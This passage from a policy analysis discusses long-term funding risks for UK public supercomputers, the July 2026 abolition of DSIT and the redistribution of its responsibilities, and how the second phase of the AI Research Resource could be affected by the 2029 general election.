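Even so, neither computing programme has the long-term budget that Coveney and Highfield wanted. Only two DSIT programmes had ten-year budgets: the National Quantum Computing Centre, with at least £287 million, and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology. DSIT's Emran Mian told the committee that too many such budgets would leave little money for new discoveries. Chapman also preferred flexibility, and quoted a foreign counterpart who thought seven-year budgets were both the best and the worst thing about their country's science.

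Their objection is sensible for research in general but weaker for a supercomputer. A government that buys one knows the machine will need electricity and staff for about five years and then have to be replaced. If the Edinburgh supercomputer opens in early 2028, around three of its five years will come after the current investment budgets end. DSIT has included those years in the £750 million, but a future Treasury could still reconsider the last part of that sum.

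The government can make promises that extend beyond a Spending Review period. Mian said the Treasury had agreed that DSIT could commit to buying a quantum computer in the next review period if the machine met set performance criteria. DSIT has announced no similar guarantee for the AIRR's running costs.

A project can also lose its funding after large sums have been spent on it. In February 2026, UKRI decided to stop funding a research aircraft because it no longer considered the aircraft good value, even though it had spent £46 million of a £49 million upgrade. Most of the new instruments may still be useful on land or at sea. A public supercomputer that proved expensive to run could lose funding for the same reason.

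### The end of DSIT

DSIT, the department that wrote the AI Hardware Plan, lasted only six more weeks. Burnham abolished it on 20 July 2026, the day he became prime minister, after a weekend of press reports that he would. University leaders had feared that research would become an "afterthought" in a larger ministry, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). Liz Kendall and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, left the government. Kanishka Narayan stayed as AI minister and gained the right to attend cabinet.

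Ministers argued in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, that technology and innovation are part of every industry and public service, so departments closer to those areas should be responsible for them. Science and innovation went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) under Jonathan Reynolds. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the team that runs the government's digital services went to the culture department.

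The fact sheet did not assign responsibility for compute to anyone, but BIST seems to have taken over most of the work, since it published the AIRR studies in November. It announced the chip contracts jointly with the Cabinet Office, and Narayan works across both.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Heloise Dunlop called the department's break-up an example of government short-termism. Dunlop argued that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation in 2023. Reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost working time is included. Dunlop also thought it would be harder to coordinate AI policy across three departments, each with many other responsibilities. This complaint about the officials who buy computers is much the same as the one Coveney and Highfield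 made about the computers themselves.

Others were less worried. Hillman (2026), in *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*, argued that the people in charge matter more than how departments are arranged. Narayan stayed on as minister, which gives that view some support in the case of compute. The head of the British cloud company Civo welcomed the minister's cabinet seat as reassuring, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*.

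The reorganisation does not appear to have changed any funding amounts or cancelled any machines. Officials briefed possible hosts for the AIRR computer a week after Burnham took office, and UKRI began buying the Edinburgh hardware within days of that briefing. EPCC reported that Narayan signed a steel beam at the Edinburgh site on 22 September and called the computer "a vital national asset".

Moving staff and responsibilities between departments after Burnham abolished DSIT could easily account for some of the delay to the chip contracts, although ministers have not said so. The change to the Edinburgh tender is less likely to be connected to the reorganisation. It came ten days after the abolition, but UKRI gave a separate reason for it, and Chapman had told MPs in June that the purchase was about to begin.

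### The next general election

A change of governing party would be a harder test of these promises. The next general election must take place by mid-August 2029. If the current dates hold, the Edinburgh computer and the first phase of the AIRR machine will have been running for more than a year by then, and a new government would save little by closing them.

The AIRR machine's second phase, with its £250 million order for further specialised chips, is more exposed to the next election. Unless it opens in the first few months of the 2029–30 financial year, it will open after the last possible election date.

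A government elected in 2029 could decide that one phase was enough and cancel the second. Cancelling would cost little if the money had only been budgeted, and much more if suppliers had already signed contracts and begun making the chips. Whether the second phase survives therefore depends largely on how much of it ministers order before the election. But ordering early would give them less time to see whether the first British chips work.
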